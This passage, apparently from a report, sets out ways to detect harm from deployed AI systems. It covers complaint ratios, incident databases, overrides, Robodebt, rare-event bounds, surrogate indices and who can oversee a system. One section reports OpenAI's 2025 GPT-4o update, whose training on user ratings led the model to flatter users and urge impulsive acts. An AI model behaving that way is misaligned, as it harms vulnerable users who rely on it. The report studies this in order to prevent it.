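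A vendor that serves many employers already has much of this data, which made the pymetrics study possible. But the company shared it voluntarily, under a confidentiality agreement that ended the researchers' access in December 2025. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing their data. They suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the European Union does for very large online platforms. Even then, one vendor's records would not show whether its competitors reject the same people.

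Without using any personal data, regulators could send the same invented applications through every vendor's software and check how often the systems reject the same ones. Bone and colleagues recommend standard audits that would allow this comparison. The test would show whether the systems share errors, but not how many real people they shut out, because that also depends on where people apply. To estimate that number, a regulator could ask a random sample of job-seekers how many applications they had made and how many had led to an interview.

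## What do complaints and incident reports add?

Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to ask about in a survey. Suppose the tenants' service drafts a letter in which a tenant apologises for owing £900, and her landlord later uses it in court as proof of a debt she disputes. The council tracks arrears and evictions, but not careless admissions in letters. When she complains, it learns of the problem and can search the service's other letters for the same mistake.

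People also catch faults that automatic alarms miss. Yan and colleagues (2025) found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in cloud services for generative AI (cited in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

### Why a count of complaints is not a rate

The number of complaints depends on how many people use a system, how many of them it harms, and how many of the people harmed complain. If the council receives 30 complaints in March and 60 in April, a rise in any of these three could explain the increase.

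| Month and explanation | Users | Share harmed | Share of harmed users who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 10,000 | 3% | 10% | 30 |
| April, if more people used the service | 20,000 | 3% | 10% | 60 |
| April, if the service became more harmful | 10,000 | 6% | 10% | 60 |
| April, if a newspaper story encouraged complaints | 10,000 | 3% | 20% | 60 |

The council knows how many people use the service, so it can check the first explanation. It can't tell the other two apart using only the complaints. To do that, it could phone a random sample of users and ask whether the service has harmed them and, if so, whether they complained.

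A fall in complaints can be just as misleading. Tenants may have stopped complaining because nobody replied, or because they lost their homes and have more urgent things to do. Some complaints are also mistaken, as when a tenant blames the service for correct advice she didn't like.

### A ratio from drug safety

Drug regulators have the same problem. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, but nobody knows how many patients had the same symptoms and didn't report them. The *proportional reporting ratio* doesn't require that number because it compares reports only with other reports.

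Suppose a national database collects complaints about housing chatbots, including some that a chatbot told a tenant to miss a court hearing.

| | Complaints about missed hearings | All complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot | 40 | 400 | 10% |
| All other chatbots | 200 | 10,000 | 2% |

ratio = (40 ÷ 400) ÷ (200 ÷ 10,000) = 10% ÷ 2% = 5

Complaints about this chatbot are five times as likely to involve a missed hearing as complaints about the others. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 3.6 to 6.9. One common rule in drug safety treats a ratio of 2 or more as a signal if there are at least three cases and the result passes a test for chance. The complaints about this chatbot easily meet that standard, so somebody should read the 40 that involve missed hearings, remove any duplicates, and ask the chatbot a few hundred questions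 about court hearings.

The ratio can be 5 even if the chatbot's users are no more likely than the other chatbots' users to miss a hearing. Suppose it has 100,000 users and the others have 500,000 between them. Then each group has sent 0.4 complaints about missed hearings per 1,000 users. The ratio is 5 only because this chatbot's users complain far less about everything else. If its developer fixed a fault that caused 200 of those other complaints, the ratio would rise to 10 even though no more hearings were missed.

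A faulty chatbot can also have a low ratio. If it caused five times as many problems of every kind as its competitors, missed hearings would make up the same share of complaints for each chatbot, so the ratio would be 1. The ratio would also be close to 1 if all the chatbots made the same mistake equally often, which is plausible because language models share many errors.

### Finding the groups that a system harms most

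Complaints can support a stronger conclusion when they are about one system and its operator knows who uses it. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of the users.

Suppose tenants with poor English are 20% of the service's users but send 40% of the complaints, which is twice their share. They may suffer more harm, or they may just complain more readily. The method therefore needs an assumption about how much more readily any group reports. If a group is over-represented by a factor of at least *β*, and it sends at most *b* times as many reports per case of harm as users in general, then:

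its risk of harm ÷ the average risk ≥ *β* ÷ *b*

With a *β* of 2 and a *b* of 1.25, tenants with poor English are at least 1.6 times as likely to suffer harm as the average user. But we can't tell from the reports whether 1.25 is the right figure for *b*. The method can also miss a group that rarely complains. If these tenants suffered harm twice as often as average but were half as likely to report it, their share of complaints would match their share of users, and the method would not flag them.

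To avoid waiting for a fixed number of reports, Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, one of which keeps a running score for each group, like the one described earlier for error rates. Each new report multiplies the score by:

1 + *λ*(*x* − *βμ*)

Here *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, *μ* is the group's share of users, and *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that the method adjusts as reports arrive. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users, *β* is 2 and *λ* stays at 1. A report from the group multiplies the score by 1.8, and a report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If the group sends half of the reports, the score grows by about 20% per report on average.

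The alarm sounds when a group's score reaches the number of groups divided by the acceptable chance of a false alarm (a Bonferroni correction). With 29 groups and a 10% chance, the threshold is 290. The group that sends half the reports would typically reach it after about 31 reports. The calculation assumes that reports arrive independently and that the mix of people reporting doesn't change, but the researchers say the method can be adapted if these assumptions fail.

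Dai and colleagues first tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. They divided people into 29 overlapping groups by age and sex. With a *β* of 2, the running score flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May, two days before regulators authorised a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds. Later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk, so the method might have found the pattern sooner. But the researchers selected the myocarditis reports in hindsight. In early 2021, someone would first have had to suspect myocarditis, perhaps from doctors' accounts of individual patients.

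Their second test used real mortgage decisions from 2019 but simulated complaints. An applicant counted as harmed if a lender refused them a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. With 115 groups and a *β* of 1.2, the first alarm came after an average of 638 reports when financially healthy applicants were the most likely to complain. The group it identified suffered this harm 1.70 times as often as average. When applicants with the weakest finances were the most likely to complain, the alarm came after 403 reports, and the group it identified suffered the harm 1.65 times as often as average.

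Those results are good, but a faster, less rigorous test did badly when *β* was 1.6 and most complaints came from people with weak finances. It raised an alarm after only 271 reports, and the groups it flagged suffered the harm just 1.05 times as often as average. No one has yet tried the method on real complaints about an AI system, where people may not know that a model made the decision or that other applicants fared better.

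### Public databases of AI incidents

Complaints to an operator usually stay private, but two public collections try to gather failures from across the industry. The AI Incident Database records alleged harms and near misses involving AI systems. Anyone can submit a case, and a leaderboard encourages submissions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches reputable news media for reports of AI-related harm.

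These collections are useful for learning what can go wrong. Before opening its service, the council could search them for failures of other public chatbots and test for the same faults. But they mostly contain cases that somebody found newsworthy or took the trouble to submit. If the number of recorded incidents doubles in a year, AI may have become more harmful, more people may be using it, or journalists may be writing about it more.

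Harm spread thinly over many people is especially easy to miss. Suppose a shopping assistant's mistake costs 100,000 customers £3 each. Few would notice, and no newspaper would write about any one of them. A single customer who lost £300,000 would probably make the news, although the total loss is the same. Sidhu and colleagues note that developers and operators may also be unable to detect diffuse harms. Detection then depends on whether the people affected can tell that something has happened to them.

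Even when someone reports such a harm, the databases have no agreed way to count it. If the tenants' service gives 10,000 people the same wrong benefit threshold, that could be one incident or 10,000. Counting it as one makes it look no more important than a single bad answer, but counting it as 10,000 could let entries from one software fault outnumber all the others in the database. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem in the field.

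Definitions of an incident also differ. The OECD's requires actual harm, while the AI Incident Database includes near misses. The database offers several classification schemes because reasonable people may classify the same case differently, but nobody has applied any of them to every case. An analyst would therefore have to classify many of the cases before calculating a proportional reporting ratio.

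Aviation and other mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, because a plane that almost hits another can reveal the same hazard as a crash. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI, and no agreement on what an incident report is for. A report meant to explain a failure needs logs, model versions and a history of recent changes, while one meant only to prompt an investigation can be much shorter. Sidhu and colleagues propose a common reporting template and monitoring guidelines, which organisations could adopt without waiting for a legal duty to report.

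### Experts' overrides as early reports

An expert who rejects an AI system's recommendation is reporting a problem, even if she never files a complaint. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes collecting these rejections, along with other information about how professionals use AI, and looking for patterns. The name refers to the study of disease in populations. Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer decades before anyone understood the molecular mechanism, and Tempest-Walters hopes to find risky AI advice without understanding how a model produced it.

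The system would record eight things about each exchange:

- the task, the AI's recommendation and its stated reasons
- how much harm a wrong recommendation could do
- how well the recommendation fits the organisation's policy, and how well the evidence supports the reasons
- whether the expert overrode the recommendation, and what she chose instead

Another language model would fill in most of these fields and score the two kinds of fit as high, medium or low. In an imagined example, an AI recommends refusing a mortgage because the applicant recently started her job. The judging model gives this reasoning a low score because research has found that a short employment history is a weak predictor of default after accounting for income stability. The lender's expert overrides the recommendation and eventually approves the loan with conditions. If experts often did this for similar applicants,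 the lender would know where its AI was unreliable and what its staff preferred.

The supporting evidence is thin. Tempest-Walters applied the scoring to 19 invented rheumatology cases, for which an earlier study had published treatment plans by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists. The judging model scored every plan twice and gave the same policy score 84% of the time and the same evidence score 81% of the time. This shows that the model is fairly consistent, but not that human experts would agree with its scores or that low scores predict harm to patients. Tempest-Walters also reconstructed the overrides from the published plans, because nobody overrode an AI during the demonstration.

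The scores may be misleading. The specialists' plans scored slightly lower for evidence than GPT-4's, apparently because the specialists wrote brief justifications and relied on some evidence that was not in the guideline the judging model used. An organisation that trusted the score could wrongly blame its experts.

Overrides are also not a fully independent check, because the experts would see the scores before deciding. Tempest-Walters acknowledges this and plans to test the scores against later outcomes instead. The software would invite an override only when one of the scores was medium or low, so a bad recommendation could pass without one if the judging model rated it highly. A drop in overrides could mean that the AI has improved or that busy experts have stopped reading its advice.

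### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that an organisation can receive plenty of warnings and still carry on. The scheme used automated calculation, not machine learning. It tried to recover benefit payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the calculation:

1. Take the person's income for the whole year from tax records.
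2. Divide it equally among the year's 26 fortnights.
3. Compare this average with the income the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average is higher, ask the person to prove that they did not under-report.
5. If they can't, demand repayment.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefits. The formula spreads her income evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. Her tax record, her reports and the arithmetic are all correct, but the assumption that she earned the same amount every fortnight is wrong. An article on Austaxpolicy explains that this assumption is unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours. It fits students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year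 don't coincide.

Ministers approved the Robodebt scheme in March 2015 as a budget measure, so officials expected it to save money. Its purpose was to recover money people owed. But a false debt also counted as a saving if the person paid it, so officials could not have learned from the savings that the formula was wrong. The Royal Commission's preface, in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, criticises how far public servants went to oblige ministers on a "quest for savings".

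The first warning came before the scheme began. The Royal Commission found that the social services department had advised that using averages in this way was unlawful, but that the proposal ministers approved mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

The next warnings came from the public. The Law Society Journal reports that the scheme was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week by Christmas 2016. InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a 'red flag' for watchdog* (2023) reports that social security complaints to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government departments, almost doubled between October and December. The scheme had been growing quickly, so this rise alone couldn't show how many debts were false. The department could have found out by comparing a random sample of a few hundred debts with payslips. Instead, it paused the scheme in January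 2017 to improve people's experience of it, and kept the averaging.

Complaints about robodebt prompted the Ombudsman to investigate. The Ombudsman's report, published in April 2017, identified several flaws but didn't say that income averaging was unlawful. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports that the Royal Commission concluded the investigation "did more harm than good" because it helped the scheme's supporters deflect criticism.

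The Ombudsman did not have all the facts. The New Daily's *Department withheld key robodebt advice from Commonwealth Ombudsman* (2023) reports testimony that the department had held back documents about the scheme's possible illegality. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found, on the balance of probabilities, that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It did not refer the official for prosecution, because it had too little admissible evidence. The Royal Commission also blamed the Ombudsman's office, which had drafted a passage on legality and left it out of the report.

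People who appealed often won, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging. But each ruling dealt with one person's debt, and the department kept using the same formula for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the tribunal publish important decisions of this kind, and that officials set up a system to alert senior staff to them. It also called for better ways for front-line staff to report problems to their managers.

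According to the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission, most of the people affected were targeted after the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent. The version that ran from early 2017 carried out 681,292 reviews. The government did not stop relying solely on averages until November 2019, shortly after its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. In 2020 it decided to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and repay the money it had collected.

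## How early can poor behaviour be recognised, before serious harm?

People usually complain only after something has gone wrong for them. To act sooner, an organisation has to recognise trouble from weaker evidence, such as an odd test result or a colleague's unease. In April 2025, OpenAI had evidence of this kind about an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, but released the update anyway.

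### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updates a model by testing many small training changes separately, then combining them in a single model and evaluating it. OpenAI trains the model on several reward signals at once.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT, which was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

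The combined model also did generally well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI also asks experienced staff to spend time talking to each new model, and some of them said that this one felt slightly off or worried about its tone and style. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results than to the staff's vague concerns, and released the model.

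OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It then spent two days watching early usage, internal signals and users' feedback. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, but does not estimate how many people it harmed.

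OpenAI has given two explanations for the fault. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT evolves. The longer account, published on 2 May, added that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The two explanations are compatible, but OpenAI called the second an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time to see which mattered.

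### What OpenAI could have known before the launch

The testers hadn't quite found the problem, though in hindsight it can seem that they had. A complaint about tone could have meant that the model was too chatty or too formal. OpenAI also says that it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that made flattery more dangerous. People remember the warnings that turned out to be right. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, and it doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about one that caused no trouble.

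However, OpenAI already had some of the relevant facts. Its published rules for its models' behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. They could also have worked out that the A/B test was a poor check, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the company had just trained the model to earn better ones. Agreement between the reward and the test was therefore weak evidence that either was right, as it is between judges that share the same errors.

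OpenAI couldn't have known that the update was harmful, but it had good reason to test for sycophancy before releasing it. A few hundred prompts in which a user describes a false belief or a reckless plan would probably have been enough to detect it. The company has since said it will test for sycophancy as part of its release process, and will block a release on its staff's judgement even when the A/B tests look good.

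### What a clean test can't rule out

Flattery was common in the updated model, which is why OpenAI recognised it within days. Severe harm is usually much rarer. Suppose an update would push one user in 20,000 into a serious crisis, and the developer first tries it on 10,000 people. The probability that none of them has a crisis is:

(1 − 1/20,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

The developer would therefore probably see nothing wrong. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, and the same rate among that many people would mean 25,000 crises.

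If no harm has been seen among *n* people, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of harm is roughly 3/*n*. When the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the rule, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication, for use with more than 30 patients.

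The table applies it to the example.

| People in the test | Chance of seeing no crisis, if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Upper limit on the rate if there is no crisis | The same limit among 500 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 1 in 333 | 1,500,000 |
| 10,000 | 61% | 1 in 3,333 | 150,000 |
| 60,000 | 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 25,000 |

The upper limit is deliberately pessimistic and should not be treated as a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using it to compare risks or add them together can mislead. If one chatbot has a clean record with 1,000 users and another with 10,000, the limit is ten times higher for the first, but only because fewer people have tried it. If none of ten kinds of harm occurred in a test of *n* people, the limit for all ten together is 3/*n*, not the sum of ten separate limits.

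A short test often reveals less than the rule suggests, because it also misses harms that develop slowly. Even when a crisis happens during the test, somebody has to notice it and recognise that the system might have caused it.

Harm is especially hard to detect in a test if it also happens without the chatbot. Suppose one person in 2,000 would have a crisis during the test anyway, and the chatbot causes one more crisis per 20,000 people. The rate rises from 5 to 5.5 per 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the 5% significance level, the developer would need about 3.3 million people in each group, which would make the test not very different from a release.

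### Looking for something more common

A developer can measure something that happens earlier and more often instead of waiting for rare harms. A *leading indicator* is an early measurement that people believe predicts a later harm. Near misses, like those that aviation collects, are one source of leading indicators.

Suppose the tenants' service gives dangerous advice about court hearings twenty times a month. Perhaps one in fifty of those tenants loses her home, while the rest ask a friend, read the summons again or find a sympathetic judge. The service would then cause one eviction every two and a half months, and the council might not learn of any for most of a year. But it could find several of the dangerous answers in the first week by checking what the service tells tenants about hearings.

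Similarly, a test that measured flattery could have caught the GPT-4o update before launch, when nobody could have counted the crises it might cause. The ratings of disempowerment potential described earlier are also leading indicators.

An indicator is useful only while it tracks the harm. The council might respond to its near misses by stopping the service from discussing court hearings. The monthly report would then show no dangerous advice, but the service would also stop reminding hundreds of tenants to attend, and more of them might miss their hearings.

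### A heart drug that improved the wrong measure

Something like this happened in medicine. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many premature heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* notes that they did so without verified evidence that the drugs reduced the risk of sudden death.

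The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was meant to provide that evidence. It recruited 2,309 heart-attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms from them. Researchers tried up to three drugs on each patient, and in 1,727 patients (75%) a drug suppressed the beats. Only these patients entered the main part of the trial, where they received either that drug or a placebo at random. The leading indicator had therefore already improved in all of them.

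*Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, two of the three drugs in the trial, 56 had died (7.7%). Of the 725 taking a placebo, 22 had died (3.0%). The risk of death was about 2.5 times as high with the drugs (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5). The researchers stopped the part of the trial testing those two drugs.

The premature beats did predict death, and the drugs suppressed them, but it was a mistake to conclude that suppressing the beats would save lives. The beats may have been a sign of damage that the drugs didn't repair, and the drugs evidently did harm that didn't show up in the beats. A doctor who had only the heart recordings would have thought the treatment was working. A doctor who saw one of these patients die would not have suspected the drug either, because such patients sometimes die suddenly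 without it.

The trial doesn't prove that leading indicators usually fail, or even that these drugs are bad for everyone. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the result to many kinds of heart patient that the trial didn't include.

### The surrogate index

CAST relied on a single early measure. Economists have developed a more careful method that combines several. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) uses two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that has run long enough to show short-term outcomes but not the long-term one. The other comes from older records that contain both kinds of outcome but do not show who received the treatment.

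The analyst first uses the older records to predict the long-term outcome from the short-term ones. This prediction is the *surrogate index*. The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment and compares the two groups. In the simplest version, the analyst multiplies the treatment's effect on each short-term measure by that measure's weight in the prediction, then adds up the results.

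Here is how the council could use it to estimate whether a new version of its service will prevent evictions over the next year. The numbers are invented.

| Measure after one month | Effect of the new version | Extra risk of eviction in past records | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant missed a rent payment | +5 points | 4 points | +0.2 points |
| Tenant left a landlord's letter unanswered | −10 points | 6 points | −0.6 points |
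| Predicted effect on evictions | | | −0.4 points |

The index predicts four fewer evictions for every 1,000 tenants, even though one of the two measures got worse. Without the index, the council would have had to guess how much an unanswered letter matters compared with a missed payment.

The method needs a fair experiment, which random assignment provides, and short-term measures that predict evictions equally well in both sets of data. The key assumption is *surrogacy*, which means that among tenants with the same background and the same results after one month, the version they used makes no further difference to their risk of eviction. The whole effect of the new version on evictions must pass through the things the council measured.

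Suppose the new version encourages tenants to take out expensive loans. After a month they have paid the rent and answered their letters, so the index looks good. In the autumn they can't repay the loans and some lose their homes, but the council would still have calculated the same −0.4 points.

The council could not detect this mistake from its data. The experiment doesn't yet include evictions, and the older records don't include the new version, so the council can't check whether the version affects evictions by another route. Athey and colleagues state that the surrogacy assumption can't be tested in this basic form of the method. Adding more short-term measures makes the assumption more plausible, but the council would have needed to think of measuring loans.

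Surrogacy can fail even when the council has measured everything the service changes. A tenant with a supportive family may be more likely to answer letters and less likely to be evicted, in which case past records exaggerate how much answering letters helps. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how such hidden causes lead to overestimates. At worst, hidden causes produce the *surrogate paradox*, in which people use a product more in the short term but fewer of them stay in the long term.

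Athey and colleagues could test the method because they had unusually complete data from a job-training programme at four sites in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and tried to predict them using the other three. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and benefits, they came close to the true effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. They recommend building a library of indexes that have passed this kind of check.

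This is an impressive result, but a developer that updates its model five times in a year can't wait six quarters (a year and a half) to decide about each update.

### How often do early results point the wrong way?

Large online platforms have more experience than anyone of judging long-term effects from early results, because they run thousands of short experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that changes rarely have opposite effects in the short and long term. Microsoft had looked through its experiments and found none in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the other direction.

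*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared early predictions from a surrogate index at Netflix with the results after two months. The predictions and results agreed about 95% of the time on whether an effect was statistically significant. That figure overstates how well the index works, because most of the tests had no significant effect. Of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also passed at two months. The index would have missed 35% of the changes that passed at two months.

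A more elaborate index isn't always worth the trouble. Sigerson and colleagues' participants found it hard to beat an early measurement of the outcome they cared about, such as using first-week visits to predict later visits. But *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found a case where an index did much better. After one month, the index could estimate effects on revenue over 18 months, while a policy based directly on revenue in the first one to six months was not detectably better than the company's previous approach.

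The participants named some exceptions, including changes to the quality of what people see. Sigerson and colleagues give these examples.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook stopped using some quality signals, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users | Activity was higher after one month | Activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time was higher after three months |
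| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent was lower at first | Time spent was higher after a year |

Flattery seems to be another such exception, since people enjoy it at once but may tire of it or regret it later. The general finding that early results are reliable therefore gives little reason to trust them in a case like GPT-4o's.

There are two more reasons for caution. The platforms were mostly trying to predict whether people would keep using their products, and by that standard a companion chatbot that made its users lonelier and more dependent could count as a success. The platforms also tend to stop an experiment early if it is obviously going badly, so they have less long-term evidence about harmful changes than about good ones.

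One participant gave an example of Goodhart's law. In past experiments, people who were active after seven days were often still active after 60. A team that wanted better results could send everyone a notification every seven days. More people would be active on day seven, but their activity would no longer be a sign that they would stay. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that platforms need at least a few long experiments to find out whether their short-term measures can be trusted.

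### Why poor behaviour looks like ordinary imperfection

Even with a good indicator, somebody has to decide when a result is bad enough to matter. Every AI system makes mistakes, and a housing adviser who sees the service misquote a benefit threshold has probably seen it do so before. To know whether this is a new problem, she would need a standard for how many such mistakes are acceptable, and often nobody has set one. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy, but it would have needed a way to measure agreement with users and a limit on how much was acceptable.

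Without a fixed standard, people compare this month with last month. If the share of wrong answers starts at 5.0% and rises by 0.1 points a month, no month will seem much worse than the one before, but after 20 months the share will be 7.0%. By then the staff will be used to it, and they may tell a shocked new colleague that the service has always been like that. A control chart that keeps the original baseline can catch such a rise. If somebody updates the baseline every few months, it will rise with the share of wrong answers, and the chart can miss the increase.

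A run of good luck can also make people check less. *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (Allspaw, 2026) gives the example of staff who edit customer messages drafted by an AI system. After a period without major problems, their editing gets lighter and their checklists shorter.

Less careful human review can make results worse even while the system improves. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious mistake and editors catch 90% of them, so 0.5% of the messages customers receive are wrong. A year later, only 3% of drafts contain a serious mistake, but the editors now skim and catch only half, so 1.5% of messages are wrong. The error rate for customers has tripled, but an evaluator who measured only the drafts would report 40% fewer mistakes.

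Staff can hide a problem by working hard as well as by relaxing. Allspaw describes a pattern from David Woods and Sidney Dekker's research on how new technology changes people's work. A new system lets people do more, and others soon expect more of them. The system also brings complications that its designers did not foresee, and its users invent workarounds to keep up. From a distance, everything appears to run smoothly. Eventually something happens that the workarounds can't handle, and investigators, who never knew about the complications, blame human error.

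At the council, an adviser might notice that the service often gets court dates wrong, and start phoning every tenant who has a hearing to confirm the date. Few tenants miss a hearing, so the council concludes that the service handles court cases well and promotes it to more people. The adviser can't phone them all, and when three tenants miss their hearings in the same week, her manager asks why she didn't check.

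Tenants were doing well until that week, but partly because of the adviser's phone calls, so their outcomes were a poor measure of the service itself. To see the problem earlier, the council could compare the service's original answers with what tenants finally heard. It could also ask its staff which answers they never trust. In one of Allspaw's examples, programmers make a rule never to let an AI agent change the code that controls who can log in. A list of such rules would show a manager where experienced people expect the system to fail.

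Allspaw says he made up his AI examples as plausible cases, so they are not evidence of how often this happens. The pattern is also loose enough to fit many failures in hindsight. Still, asking staff about their workarounds takes little effort, and they are likely to know things that no dashboard shows.

### Acting too early and acting too late

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems gain new abilities quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. If a government acts too early, its rules may be ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed to harm. Other organisations face the same dilemma when they decide whether to act on weak evidence.

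Technology policy researcher David Collingridge described an older version of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects. By the time people understand the effects, they have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Collingridge's dilemma is less severe when a system remains easy to change. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, so it could learn from what happened after the launch and undo the mistake, though not any harm from those few days. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define what it has learned, can't do this because nobody can recall the copies. The council can turn off its service in an afternoon, but if it has dismissed its housing advisers, it will have nothing to offer tenants instead. Keeping the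 ability to reverse a deployment is therefore worth some money, because it makes waiting for evidence less dangerous.

CAST illustrates the opposite risk. The doctors who prescribed those drugs acted early, on a plausible warning sign, to prevent deaths. If they had waited for a trial, fewer of their patients might have died. Prompt action is safer when it is unlikely to do much harm, and people should also check this rather than assume it.

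False alarms are a problem too. Suppose that one update in ten is harmful, and that testers say a model feels slightly off before 90% of harmful updates and 40% of harmless ones. These are guesses, because OpenAI has not published such figures. Out of 100 updates, the testers would raise concerns about nine of the ten harmful ones and 36 of the 90 harmless ones, so only one in five of their concerns would be correct.

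If OpenAI cancelled an update every time its testers were uneasy, then over 100 updates it would lose 36 good ones to stop nine bad ones. Some of those 36 might have corrected dangerous medical advice or made the model better at helping people in a crisis, so cancelling them could lead to deaths as well as cost money. Running two extra days of tests for each concern instead would take 90 days in total. For a product with 500 million weekly users, that seems worthwhile for a chance to catch nine harmful releases, provided the extra tests measure something the original ones missed.

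## Who is placed to notice, and when should they act?

Someone has to run those extra tests, and someone has to be able to stop the release if the results are bad. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people who oversee an AI system need the understanding to recognise when to act and the control to do so. Overseers who have responsibility without control only create the illusion that a human is in charge. In practice, one organisation often has the understanding while another has the control.

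### What each party can see

The developer of the tenants' service has the transcripts and the ratings, but doesn't know which tenants later lost their homes. The council has figures on arrears, but may not know that the developer changed the model last Tuesday. A tenant may know that she missed her hearing because of the service's advice, but not whether the same thing happened to anyone else.

| Who | What they can usually see | What they often lack | What they can do |
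|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test results, changes to the model, conversations on its own products | Knowledge of how customers use the model and what happens to people afterwards | Change or withdraw the model |
| Deploying organisation | Local outcomes, complaints, its staff's workarounds | The model's training data and a full record of changes | Restrict or switch off its own service |
| Users | What happened to them | Other users' experiences | Complain or stop using the system |
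| Outside researchers | Results of their own tests, sometimes data from several companies | Logs, training data and lasting access | Publish their findings |
| Regulators | Reports that companies must file, complaints from across an industry | Day-to-day data and technical staff | Demand information or changes, where the law allows |

Sidhu and colleagues conclude that nobody can see every sign of harm, because the signs are scattered among developers, cloud providers, partner companies and the makers of applications. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that developers don't know how people use their models unless the deploying organisations find out and tell them. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that they couldn't see what other companies' applications would do with their data. An employer may not even know which systems its staff use, because some of the staff ask work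 questions through personal chatbot accounts.

Sharing more data is the obvious remedy, but activity logs may contain personal details that a company can't legally share without consent. The company may also have promised its business customers to keep their data private.

Much of the information the council and the developer need from each other isn't personal, however. The developer could send the council the date of every change to the model and the weekly number of conversations about court hearings. The council could send the developer the number of tenants who missed a hearing. If that number rose just after a change, both would have a reason to investigate. They should write this exchange into the contract, because each may prefer to say as little as possible once something has gone wrong.

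### Why organisations avoid looking

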